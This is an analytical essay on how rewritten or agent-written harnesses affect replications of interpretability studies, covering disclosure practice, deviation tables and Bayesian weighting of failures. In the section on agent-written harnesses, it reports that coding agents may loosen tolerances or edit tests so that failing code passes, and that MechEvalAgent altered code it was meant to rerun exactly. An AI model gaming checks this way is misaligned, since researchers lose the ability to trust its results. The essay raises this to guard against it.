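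Replicators often point to a second implementation as evidence that the first one works. This assumes that people who write the same program separately will make different mistakes, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Engineers had relied on the same assumption when they proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification and ran each on a million test cases.

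The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than independent errors would produce, and eight failed together in two of those cases. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which oil companies use to map rock layers. The packages implemented the same published mathematics in the same programming language and received the same data and settings. The disagreement between their results grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. The differences weren't random, so rounding couldn't have been the only cause.

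The two studies are largely consistent with each other. Comparing programs is a good way to find mistakes and ambiguous descriptions. Agreement between programs is weaker evidence that they are correct, and its strength depends on what they have in common. *JLence* closely matched the results in the blog post it was based on, which makes a coding mistake in either program unlikely, but a mistake in the post's description would have affected both. Lederman and Mahowald's code for concept injection and the code behind *Introspection or entropy?* may both be based on Parikh's. If so, agreement between them is little evidence that the inherited parts are correct.

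Comparing programs also reveals more when they were built from different sources. The Olmo code followed Anthropic's released implementation, while *JLence* followed a post. Comparing them shows that they differ in the target layer and the averaging, which each program's own tests had missed.

### Harnesses written by coding agents

With coding agents, a second implementation takes very little effort. An agent rebuilt the lens for Nanda and colleagues, and the person who did the GPT-2 repetition used AI to write all the code. A researcher could easily ask an agent for five harnesses and treat their agreement as confirmation.

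Five runs of one agent shouldn't be counted as five independent rewrites. They share the same model and the same paper, so if the agent misreads "layer 16" once, it is likely to misread it again. Knight and Leveson's students had different training, and their errors still coincided. Using agents from different companies is somewhat better, but they have probably learned from much of the same public code. An agent that can open the original repository may also translate it instead of working from the paper. A translation can help run the method on other hardware, but it keeps the original's mistakes and shouldn't count as independent.

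A replicator could measure how much this matters. The Jacobian lens is a convenient test case because its equation and pseudocode give matrices of different sizes. Agents that see only the equation should produce a constant other than 1 in the target-layer test. If they all produce 1, they have probably seen the released code or a copy of it.

Tests can also miss errors when the agent that rewrote the harness writes them. An agent that takes "layer 16" to mean the input to the layer will write a gradient test for the input, and the test will pass even if the paper meant the output. The expected answers should come from a source independent of the agent, such as the mathematics or a lens that the agent hasn't seen.

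Nanda and colleagues found the paper's own evaluations very helpful for checking that a lens worked, but checking that an agent had implemented those evaluations correctly was more fiddly. The questions also have to suit the model. If it can't answer a two-step question without writing out its reasoning, the intermediate concept may never appear, and a working lens will look broken. They also recommend reading some of the individual results, as they did for word association, particularly when the agent has worked with little supervision. They admit that they "didn't sanity check very hard" when they fitted a lens to the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that lens's reasonable scores deserve less weight than the results on the smaller model.

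An agent may also get a failing test to pass by loosening the tolerance or changing the test itself. This is plausible because MechEvalAgent sometimes altered code it was supposed to rerun exactly. The easiest precaution is to keep the tests and reference outputs where the agent can't edit them.

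## How should a replicator disclose what was changed?

Readers can't judge a rewritten harness, even a well-tested one, unless the replicator says which parts are new and how they differ from the original. Machine-learning venues have reproducibility rules, but they leave most of this disclosure up to the replicator.

### What current rules require

Every paper submitted to NeurIPS must include a checklist of 16 questions. In the 2026 version, NeurIPS asks authors whether they disclose all the information needed to reproduce the main results, provide open access to the data and code, and specify the experimental settings. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify each answer in a sentence or two. Answering no isn't usually a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

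Two of the instructions nearly address partly rewritten experiments. Authors whose scripts reproduce only some of their experiments should state which ones they left out and why. Authors who use other people's code should credit it and give its version and licence. But someone who replaced an entire harness could still truthfully answer yes to every question about openness without saying how the new experiment differs from the old one, because those questions are only about whether others could repeat the new one.

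The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. In the *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the organisers welcome confirmations, partial replications and failures. They strongly recommend sharing code and ask authors to archive it with Software Heritage, which gives the code a permanent identifier. They don't prescribe a format for reporting deviations. The journal TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) handles the main review and must accept a paper before it can enter the track.

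TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* has two main criteria: whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. A reviewer could cite the first to request an account of the rewritten parts, but authors don't have to volunteer one. TMLR also rejects papers that "merely re-implement an idea that has already been reproduced before". This policy is understandable, but it discourages people from writing a second independent harness, which is often the best check on the first.

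None of these three sets of rules requires a component-by-component account of a reimplementation. Less formal schemes sometimes come closer. McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge* asked for implementation details and said the outcome should not be a simple pass or fail. *Rubric for Reproducibility Projects*, a marking scheme for a university course, gives students one point for stating whether they will use existing code or write their own. In ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a challenge held in July and August 2026, participants used coding agents to reproduce conference papers and published logbooks that included any simplifications. Asking for these is useful because an agent with a small compute budget may use fewer prompts without saying so.

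For its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS requires authors to document important or non-standard uses of language models in their methods, but exempts basic coding assistance. Using an agent to write a whole intervention harness could count as either. Replicators should disclose it anyway, because two harnesses written by the same agent may contain the same mistakes.

### Exact, close or different

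Psychologists have more detailed templates for disclosing changes. One is *The Replication Recipe* (Brandt, IJzerman and colleagues, 2014), which has 36 questions for replicators to answer. One group of questions covers the instructions, measures, stimuli, procedure, location, payment and participants. The replicator rates how closely each matches the original study (exact, close or different), then explains which differences might change the size or direction of the effect and how they tested whether they do.

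Most of this carries over to interpretability, with the prompts as the stimuli, the harness as the procedure, and the model in place of the participants. But a rating only records what the replicator believes, so the replicator needs to report a test alongside each rating. For example, the developer of the Olmo lenses would presumably have rated the hook point "exact" until a comparison with a published lens showed otherwise.

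Calling the model "different" can cover several changes at once. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. Replacing Claude with Llama changes all three, and usually also the numerical precision and the hidden text around each message. If the replicator lists these changes separately, readers can see which ones someone could still match to the original.

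Guides to preregistration address a related problem, since researchers often have to depart from a published plan. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers a table for reporting each departure's type, reason and timing, the original wording, and the effect on how the results are interpreted. Timing is especially useful here because the workspace boundary in the Llama-3.3-70B experiment moved after the experimenter had seen the results, and a reader who knows only the final boundary can't tell.

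*Execution of Reproductions*, a guide from the open-research group FORRT, recommends that researchers justify each planned change and predict its effect on the outcome, ideally before they start. A prediction makes it harder to blame a change only after the result turns out badly. Changes that become necessary along the way also belong in the final report.

FORRT also suggests developing the analysis on blinded data, for example by shuffling the outcomes so that any association is due to chance. Someone repeating concept injection could read the answers and write the grading rules without knowing which trials had an injection. They could then truthfully report that the result had not influenced the rules.

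### Caveats that don't reach the conclusion

A disclosure can be specific and still have little effect on the conclusion. The researcher who got the null result on Llama-3.1-405B disclosed three deviations that might explain it, but still considered the general claim falsified. The *JLence* README lists the France-to-China swap as reproduced even though the Germany control failed. In both cases, someone who reads only the headline sees a stronger claim than the details support.

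Other disclosures are too vague to check. A replicator might call the code a "clean re-implementation" in a methods note, which could mean that the programmer never looked at the original or just that the new code is tidy. Only the first meaning matters for independence. The person who repeated the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 was more helpful, disclosing that the released code had served as a reference and giving the size of the error in the gradient test.

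The broadest kind of disclosure is a statement that only one component changed. Junyuan Hong makes one in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (2026), which uses Llama 3.1 8B to repeat an Anthropic study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hong calls the model "the only intentional difference" and says the other choices match the paper where it specifies them. That qualification matters a lot because Anthropic hadn't released its code.

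The statement also can't cover differences that Hong didn't intend. In one test, Hong reports cosine similarities between about −0.08 and 0.08 for Claude and between −1.5 and 2.0 for Llama, but a cosine similarity can't be above 1 or below −1. Hong attributes the larger values to the length of Llama's activations, but that can't be the reason, because cosine similarity divides by length. The code, or at least the plot, must be using a different measure. This probably doesn't affect the direction of most trends, but it is a second difference from the original.

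### An emotion vector that steers the wrong way

Hong's study has two parts, a readout and an intervention. For the readout, Hong generated 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions and averaged the activations to get a vector for each emotion. The model then chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and Hong turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Hong calculated how strongly the activations along each emotion's vector correlated with the ratings.

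This part agrees well with Anthropic's results. In Llama, the vector for "content" had a correlation of 0.70 with the ratings, compared with 0.71 for "blissful" in Claude. For "hostile", the correlations were −0.71 in Llama and −0.74 in Claude.

For the intervention, Hong added an emotion vector to the activations while the model read the descriptions of half the activities, then measured how their average rating changed. Anthropic had found that emotions associated with liking an activity also made Claude like it more. In Llama, the opposite happened:

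| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from a positive emotion | +212 ("blissful") | −4.6 ("content") |
| Shift from "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between an emotion's link to preference and its steering effect | 0.85 | −0.962 |

Only three of the 35 emotions Hong tested moved the ratings in the expected direction, and Hong had required 25. But a separate criterion used the absolute value of the correlation in the last row, so −0.962 counted as a pass. Hong writes in the summary that this figure exceeds Anthropic's in magnitude, "confirming robust causal structure despite the sign inversion".

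That wording isn't justified. Anthropic's claim has a direction, and a correlation of −0.962 is strong evidence against that direction in this experiment and is further from the original result than zero would have been.

The correlation is also less impressive than its size suggests. If the emotion vectors differ mainly along one axis from pleasant to unpleasant, an emotion's link to preference and its steering effect would both depend on its place on that axis. The points would then lie close to a straight line, whether it sloped up or down. Hong also steered with the 35 emotions that had the strongest links to preference, and leaving out the weak ones tends to raise a correlation. The steering effect was tiny, but a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

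Hong's explanation for the reversal is that positive emotions make Llama like helpful activities more, but make it reject aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones so strongly that the average falls. Hong attributes this to Llama's safety training. But the rejected activities cover only three of the eight categories, and Hong also reports that "content" lowered the ratings of most activities, so ratings must have fallen for some activities in the other categories too. Publishing the average shift for each category would test the explanation directly.

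The range of the ratings doesn't fully explain the difference in scale either. Hong points out that Llama's ratings cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the shift from a positive emotion was 46 times smaller, and the shift from "hostile" was more than 400 times smaller. Hong added vectors half as long as the average activation, and one might expect them to have a larger effect, so it's worth checking that the edit reaches the right tokens.

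Hong's earlier run is the best evidence against a purely model-based explanation. It used the same Llama model with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, and all ten steered emotions moved the ratings in the expected direction, with a correlation of 0.868. Something other than the model must therefore have reversed the sign, possibly the new vectors or a change in the code between the two runs. For example, code that credited a choice to the wrong activity in the steered comparisons would reverse every shift.

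Running the old vectors through the new code, and the new vectors through the old code, would show whether the vectors or the code is responsible. Until then, the accurate summary is that the link between emotion vectors and preferences replicated on Llama, but the steering effect was small and in the wrong direction, and the cause is unknown.

### Saying what the causal claim assumes

Hong's summary combines a correlation with preference and an effect on preference into one success. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu on causal claims in interpretability, proposes a disclosure that would make this harder. Authors would state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal conclusion. In activation patching, for instance, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate another pathway that the model wasn't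 using.

Under the proposal, authors who make a causal claim would:

- state in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or an association;
- name the strategy that supports a causal reading;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible contrary finding for each core assumption;
- discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

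Lin and Liu first audited ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five presented a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true for the claim to hold. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section. Between 19 and 26 of those papers relied on a validation score in the same way, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements.

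The second audit is weaker than it sounds because its two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details, which can't show whether the main text is missing a section. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the exact counts depend on the coding rules, but still treat zero out of 30 as solid. The coders also had low agreement on how well papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The ten-paper audit included the main text, but it had only one coder, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately.

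The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Disclosure is particularly useful for replicators because a rewritten component can break an assumption that the original experiment met. For instance, treating a "yes" as detection assumes that injection doesn't cause a general bias towards "yes", but it did on Llama-3.1-8B. A replicator who replaces judged answers with the probability of "yes" relies more heavily on this assumption and should say so. Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't cover who wrote the code or how it differs from earlier code, so a replicator would also need to list the deviations.

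Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate. A list of deviations could too, and the best protection is to ask for facts that a reader can check.

### A disclosure table

The table below does this for Hong's reproduction, using what Hong's post gives. The details of the original are also Hong's.

| Component | Original | Version used | Source and commit | Reason | Test performed | Likely direction of bias |
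|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Public weights, revision not given | Claude is closed | Smaller run on several models | Towards success, because this model had done best |
| Emotion vectors | Anthropic's code | New stories, layer 21 | New code, no commit given | Code unreleased | Right emotion ranked first in 9 of 12 scenarios | Unclear |
| Readout measure | Cosine similarity | A measure that can exceed 1 | New code, no commit given | None given | None reported | Little effect on signs, but sizes not comparable |
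| Steering code | Anthropic's harness | New hook on the activity's tokens | New code, no commit given | Code unreleased | None reported | Unknown, and an error could reverse the sign |
| Steered emotions | Included "blissful" | The 35 with the strongest links to preference | New code, no commit given | "Blissful" didn't qualify | None reported | Towards a stronger correlation |
| Pass rule | Positive correlation | Correlation above 0.4 in either direction | Hong's own criterion | None given | None reported | Towards success |

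A commit identifies one exact saved version of a piece of code. Hong says Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped develop all the code. Hong also promises to release the code, and once it is public, the fourth column will be easy to fill in.

The steering code produced the surprising result and has no reported test. A reader of the original post could work this out only by comparing the methods with the results for each part. The first row also shows that Hong chose this Llama model after it had met more of the criteria than the others in the earlier run, which the phrase "the only intentional difference" leaves out. That choice makes success on the same criteria less surprising.

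The last column is partly guesswork, and replicators should fill it in before they see the results. They should also add a dated row for each later change. Ecaterina Ștefănescu did much of this in *Read, Replace, Never Rewrite* (2026), a study of a small model that reasons in vectors instead of words. Its repository contains two registered plans and a numbered, dated log of every change made after registration. It also keeps the planned test separate from the exploratory ones.

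Ștefănescu's repository also includes a strong test of rewritten code. Before doing anything else, users have to check that the new implementation's logits, loss and gradients match those of a reference implementation bit for bit. This check would go in the test column of a disclosure table, where it would be far more informative than "exact" or "faithful".

A table of deviations can list only those that someone has noticed. The third one in Hong's table was noticed only because the published plots have impossible values on their axes. Releasing the code and raw results lets other people find deviations that aren't in the table.

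### When the harness comes from someone else

Borrowed code needs a longer entry, because readers have to judge the work of the original authors, whoever wrote the harness, and the replicator who changed it. UCSC OSPO's *Introducing Levels of Reproduction and Replication in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a typical case. The person repeating a paper had neither the original code nor the trained models, but found an earlier reproduction in the journal ReScience, used some of its code, and changed or added other parts to match the paper. If the result had differed from the paper's, the cause could have been in the paper, the earlier reproduction, or the replicator's changes.

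The entry should start with the exact version of the reference code. In the README, Ștefănescu tells users to download that code but doesn't give a commit. If the maintainers update it, the test will compare the new implementation with a different version from the one Ștefănescu used. For interpretability code, the versions of the supporting libraries matter too, since an update to Hugging Face's transformers library silently broke many harnesses.

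Naming the source of reused code also lets readers judge whether two results are independent. *Introspection or entropy?* doesn't name the implementation it extends, so readers can't be sure whether it shares code, and possibly bugs, with Lederman and Mahowald's study.

FORRT warns that some licences forbid altered versions of the code, in which case a replicator needs separate permission. If the code is public but has no licence, the replicator generally needs permission to distribute a modified copy too. A replicator who can't publish the modified code should say so and describe the changes in enough detail for someone else to make them.

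The best record of modifications to the original code is a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions. BITSS's *Scoping*, part of a guide to reproducing social science research, recommends using one to show the original authors which lines changed. A diff is more reliable than a summary from memory, but a reader still needs a sentence on why each important change was necessary. The length of a change doesn't indicate its importance, since changing the layer and changing the colour of a plot can each take one line.

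The replicator should then list known faults, including open bug reports, and explain whether they affect the experiment. Someone who edited facts with EasyEdit before its maintainers corrected the ROME code would need to say which version of the equation they used. The replicator should report "no known faults" only after looking for some.

Readers also need to know whether the original authors checked the harness and exactly what they saw, because reading a draft of the results is different from running the code. FORRT advises replicators to expect several rounds of contact with the original authors, since missing details often emerge only during planning, and to discuss any comments in the report. If the authors don't reply, the replicator should note that in the entry. Lindsey's close involvement in the paper by Macar and colleagues makes their harness more likely to follow the original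 experiment, but it also means the harness isn't an independent check on that experiment.

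## How much should a rewritten component change belief in the result?

When a replication with a rewritten harness does not reproduce a published effect, a reader can doubt the claim, the harness or both. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to work out how much to doubt each.

### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are hypothetical. Before the replication, a reader gives the claim a probability of 0.70. A sound harness finds the effect with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. It can miss a real effect if, for instance, there are too few prompts. A faulty harness finds the effect with probability 0.1 whether or not the claim is true, so its results carry no information about the claim.

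After a failure, the probability that the claim is true is

P(true | failure) = P(true) × P(failure | true) / P(failure)

Suppose the harness has a 50% chance of being sound. If the claim is true, the replication fails with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If the claim is false, the replication fails with probability 0.9 whether or not the harness is sound. The overall probability of failure is 0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.655, so a failed replication lowers belief in the claim from 0.70 to 0.385 / 0.655, or 0.59.

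If the harness has a 95% chance of being sound, the same failure lowers belief to 0.38. The table also covers a more dangerous kind of faulty harness, which finds the effect half the time whether or not the claim is true.

| Chance that the harness is sound | How often a faulty harness succeeds | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.38 | 0.95 |
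| 50% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.94 |

In the first two rows, the quality of the harness greatly affects belief in the result after a failure but hardly affects it after a success. A faulty harness of this kind rarely produces a success, so a success is evidence that the harness works. If the probability that the harness is sound starts at 50%, it rises to 86% after a success and falls to 31% after a failure.

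It is reasonable to trust a harness less after it fails to reproduce the effect, even though this resembles the experimenter's regress. But the failure must also lower confidence in the claim. Someone who still gives the claim a probability of 0.70 afterward is treating the harness as certainly faulty.

A replicator moves from the first row to the second by testing the harness. Raising the chance that the harness is sound from 50% to 95% requires tests that a sound harness always passes and a faulty one passes only one time in 19. A zero-edit test is much weaker, because a harness that edits the wrong layer always passes it.

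Most of the repetitions of the two Anthropic studies also changed the model, which makes a failure even weaker evidence against the original claim. Even if a claim about Claude is true, a sound harness might find the effect in a different model only half the time. With a 95% chance that the harness is sound, a failure then lowers belief to 0.57, about as little as a failure with an untested harness on the original model. Replicators who put all their effort into checking the code may therefore gain less than they expect.

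Failed replications are weaker evidence against a result when they share code. If two replications fail using separately written harnesses, each with a 50% chance of being sound, belief in the result falls from 0.70 to 0.47. If both use the same harness, belief falls only to 0.55, because one fault could explain both failures.

### When a faulty harness succeeds

In the third row of the table, a success raises belief only from 0.70 to 0.83. Steering experiments can easily fall into this row, because the experimenter adds a concept to the activations and then looks for signs of that concept in the output. If the vector can produce the scored output directly, the experiment will succeed whether or not the model does what the paper claims.

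This is a risk when injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, as on Llama-3.1-8B; when the vector stays on while the model writes its answer; or when a swap also changes answers it should leave alone, as in *JLence*.

Searching for good settings makes a false success more likely. A faulty harness with an independent 10% chance of success at each setting has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven settings. Even a sound harness has more chances to find an effect that isn't there, so the best result from a search deserves less weight than the table suggests.

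Control trials with nothing injected can't catch these false successes, because the vector that causes them is absent. More useful controls inject the same vector before an unrelated question, switch it off before the answer, or ask which of several sentences contained the injection. If such controls reduce a faulty harness's success rate from 50% to 10%, a success in the example is worth 0.91 instead of 0.83, even if the harness still has only a 50% chance of being sound.

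### Do deviations explain failures?

Interpretability has had too few replications to settle whether a 50% chance of a faulty harness is realistic or just a convenient assumption for people who want to keep believing the claim. Psychologists have had the same argument and ran an experiment to test it.

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies and replicated 36% to 47% of them, depending on the criterion. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, attributed many of the failures to unfaithful protocols. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. Another original study found that rewording a charity appeal mailed to Koreans raised the response rate. The replicators sent 771,408 emails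 to people worldwide and got almost no responses to any version, so they could hardly have detected a difference between versions.

Before each replication, the Collaboration asked the original authors whether they endorsed the protocol, and 69% did. Replications with endorsed protocols succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the others. Gilbert and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the deviations had biased the replications towards failure.

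Members of the Collaboration disagreed in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). They wrote that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six deviations that the critics listed, and that a fourth study, on racial bias, had replicated successfully despite its move from the United States to Italy. They also noted that the studies without the original authors' endorsement included 18 whose authors had never replied, as well as 11 whose authors had raised concerns.

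Anderson and colleagues suggested that the gap could also arise because authors who doubted their own finding were less willing to endorse a replication. Endorsement would then predict success even if the protocols were equally good. A more direct measure, the rated similarity between the replication and the original, was almost uncorrelated with success (r = 0.015 on one criterion).

The two sides also disagreed about random differences between laboratories. In an earlier project, 36 laboratories repeated the same 16 studies. When Gilbert and colleagues treated each laboratory's result as the original, only 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval. They concluded that more than 34 of the Collaboration's 100 replications would have failed even if every original effect were real. In about half of those mismatches between laboratories, the later effect was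 larger than the earlier one, as you would expect from random variation. But Anderson and colleagues point out that 83% of the Collaboration's replications found smaller effects than the originals, and random differences alone don't explain a shift in one direction.

Their reply also proposed revising the disputed protocols and running the studies again. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) did this for ten studies whose original authors had raised concerns before data collection. Only one of the ten had reached statistical significance in the Collaboration's replication. The new teams revised each protocol in response to those concerns, put it through peer review, and then ran both the old and revised versions in three to nine laboratories per study. The median total sample was about 1,280 people, compared with 76 in the original studies.

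The changes could be substantial. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Content from Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* describes one study of whether priming people with the idea of action makes them more active in a later task. The Collaboration had run the study in German, but the new teams ran it in English and, in the revised protocol, replaced word fragments with scrambled sentences.

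| Version | Median effect size (r) |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| The Collaboration's replications | 0.11 |
| Same protocols, repeated in several laboratories | 0.04 |
| Revised protocols | 0.05 |

The revisions made almost no difference, according to the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due* (2020). Combining all the evidence on each effect, including the original study, gave estimates that were on average 78% smaller than the original ones. Four of the ten effects were statistically significant, three of them only weakly.

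Dismissing half of the nine failures because of their protocols would have been too generous to the original claims. The experts made specific objections before seeing the results, but addressing those objections didn't make the effects replicate. Hans IJzerman, one of the researchers, cautions that nearly all the studies the project chose had already failed to replicate once, and that expertise may matter more for findings that are known to replicate but need complicated methods.

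Interpretability may be such a case. A different wording usually leaves a psychology experiment at least partly intact, but a hook on the wrong layer can remove an effect entirely. The choice of layer also made a large, measured difference to concept injection on Llama-3.1-405B. The result from psychology shows that a plausible deviation may not explain a difference in results, and that the way to find out is to run the disputed and corrected versions side by side. It doesn't show that deviations in a harness are harmless. With an open model, the comparison takes computing time but no new participants.

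A replication rate alone doesn't show how often a flawed protocol caused the failures. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers, using original materials where they could and reviewing each protocol in advance. By their main criterion, 49.3% of the papers replicated. With the success rates from the worked example, that figure fits equally well whether 70% of claims are true and 80% of protocols are sound, or 56% of claims are true and every protocol is sound.

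The rate also depends on the criterion for success. It ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 criteria, so the 0.8 and 0.1 in the example have no fixed meaning until the replicator chooses one.

### Success with and without the authors' code

The closest evidence on rewriting code comes from one programmer, Raff, who tried to implement 255 papers, published from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, allowing for small differences. He reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%.

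He rarely suspected that a result he couldn't reproduce was false. He didn't record the reasons for each failure, but remembered unclear notation, missing steps, omitted gradients, and minor settings that turned out to matter. If he is right, most of his 93 failures came from descriptions too incomplete to implement correctly, and are weak evidence against the claims.

Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may have supplied missing details. But authors with solid results may also be more willing to answer questions, and a reply may encourage a programmer to keep trying. The same problem arose with endorsement in psychology, where nobody could tell whether the authors' cooperation improved the replication or just indicated a stronger finding.

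Raff found no significant relationship between reproducing a paper and whether its authors had released their code. Gundersen and colleagues succeeded with six of seven studies that shared code, but only five of 15 that didn't. The results differ because Gundersen and colleagues used the shared code and Raff didn't. Raff's result makes it less likely that their success with shared code came simply from code-sharing authors being more careful, because careful authors' papers should have been easier for him to reproduce too.

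In the second study, Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced four of the five papers whose original authors had shared code for their method but not for their experiments. But they failed in all five cases where the dataset they found online didn't match the one in the paper. Someone rebuilding an interpretability experiment therefore has reason to worry about the exact prompts at least as much as about missing code.

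These rates are uncertain. With only 22 studies, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between six of seven and five of 15 about 6% of the time. Gundersen and colleagues also spent at most 40 hours on each study and counted it as a partial success if even one experiment matched. They ran out of time on 12 studies, so some of the failures only show that the work takes more than 40 hours. Raff kept returning to one paper for four and a half years before he succeeded.

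If a programmer keeps changing the code until it gives the published result, a match is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt, because faulty code has had more chances to produce one. The number of attempts therefore belongs in the disclosure.

Shared materials also helped in a larger study of social science. Miske and colleagues reanalysed 143 papers using the same data and reproduced 74% at least approximately, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. Among papers that shared both data and code, the figure was 91%.

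Neither machine-learning sample gives the probability that a rewritten interpretability harness is sound. Both measured whether the published results were reproduced, without separately establishing which implementations were correct. The papers in Raff's sample all proposed new algorithms, where a mistake often shows up as poor performance, but a mistake in a lens or a steering experiment may produce plausible output. The studies that Gundersen and colleagues chose date from 2012, 2014 and 2016, before transformers existed. Neither sample covers cases where the replicator has to use a different model because the original is closed. Raff never reproduced a paper that required a computing cluster, even though he had access to one, and that finding might carry over to work on very large models.

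### How readers react to failures and disclosures

Readers weigh evidence informally, and their judgements of the people involved can change how believable a result seems without adding any evidence.

In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), Ebersole, Axt and Nosek asked 4,786 American adults to imagine that Researcher X had published an interesting result. They rated X's ability, X's ethics and how likely the result was to be true, then rated all three again after various later events. When another researcher replicated the result, the truth rating rose by 0.57 standard deviations, as it should.

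Other changes in belief are harder to justify. If a replication failed and X responded by running a follow-up study, people rated the original result as slightly more likely to be true than before the failure, although they didn't know what the follow-up had found. If X moved on to other research, the perceived truth fell by 0.24 standard deviations, with no new data. A researcher's decision to investigate might reflect confidence in the result, but it is weak evidence compared with a failed replication.

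When a researcher published a failure to replicate their own finding, people rated the finding as less likely to be true but thought better of the researcher's ability and ethics. In smaller surveys, 428 students and 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers.

Admitting a mistake also seems to help a scientist's reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, gave 281 published scientists a story in which an independent laboratory twice failed to replicate a finding. In some versions, the original author wrote that they had probably been wrong, and in others they stood by the effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant a worse reputation, scientists judging someone else gave an average of 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 without one. Those who imagined the finding was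 their own expected a worse reputation, averaging 2.87 across both versions, compared with 2.24 for those judging someone else.

Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication damages the original researcher's reputation. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* suggests that the worry may be well founded, citing a survey by Ebersole, Axt and Nosek in which a failed replication lowered ratings of the original researcher slightly to moderately, particularly if the researcher criticised the replication. All of these judgements concern imagined scientists. In a real dispute, the criticism may be correct. The null result on Llama-3.1-405B shows why an original author should be free to point out a poor choice of layer.

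These experiments were about how original authors respond to failure. None covers interpretability or tests how readers respond when a replicator discloses a deviation or a rewritten component. A direct test would give readers the same replication with and without a list of deviations, then ask separately how much they trust the replicator, the harness and the original claim.

Trust in a replicator and trust in the replicator's result should sometimes move in different directions. Suppose a replicator reports a failure, and readers assume a 95% chance that the harness is sound. The replicator then discloses that the steering code is new and untested, which lowers that chance to 50%. Readers have good reason to think better of the replicator for saying so, but in the worked example their belief in the original claim should rise from 0.38 to 0.59, because the failure is now weaker evidence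 against it. Giving the failure more weight because the replicator was honest would be a mistake, since that honesty isn't evidence that the code works.
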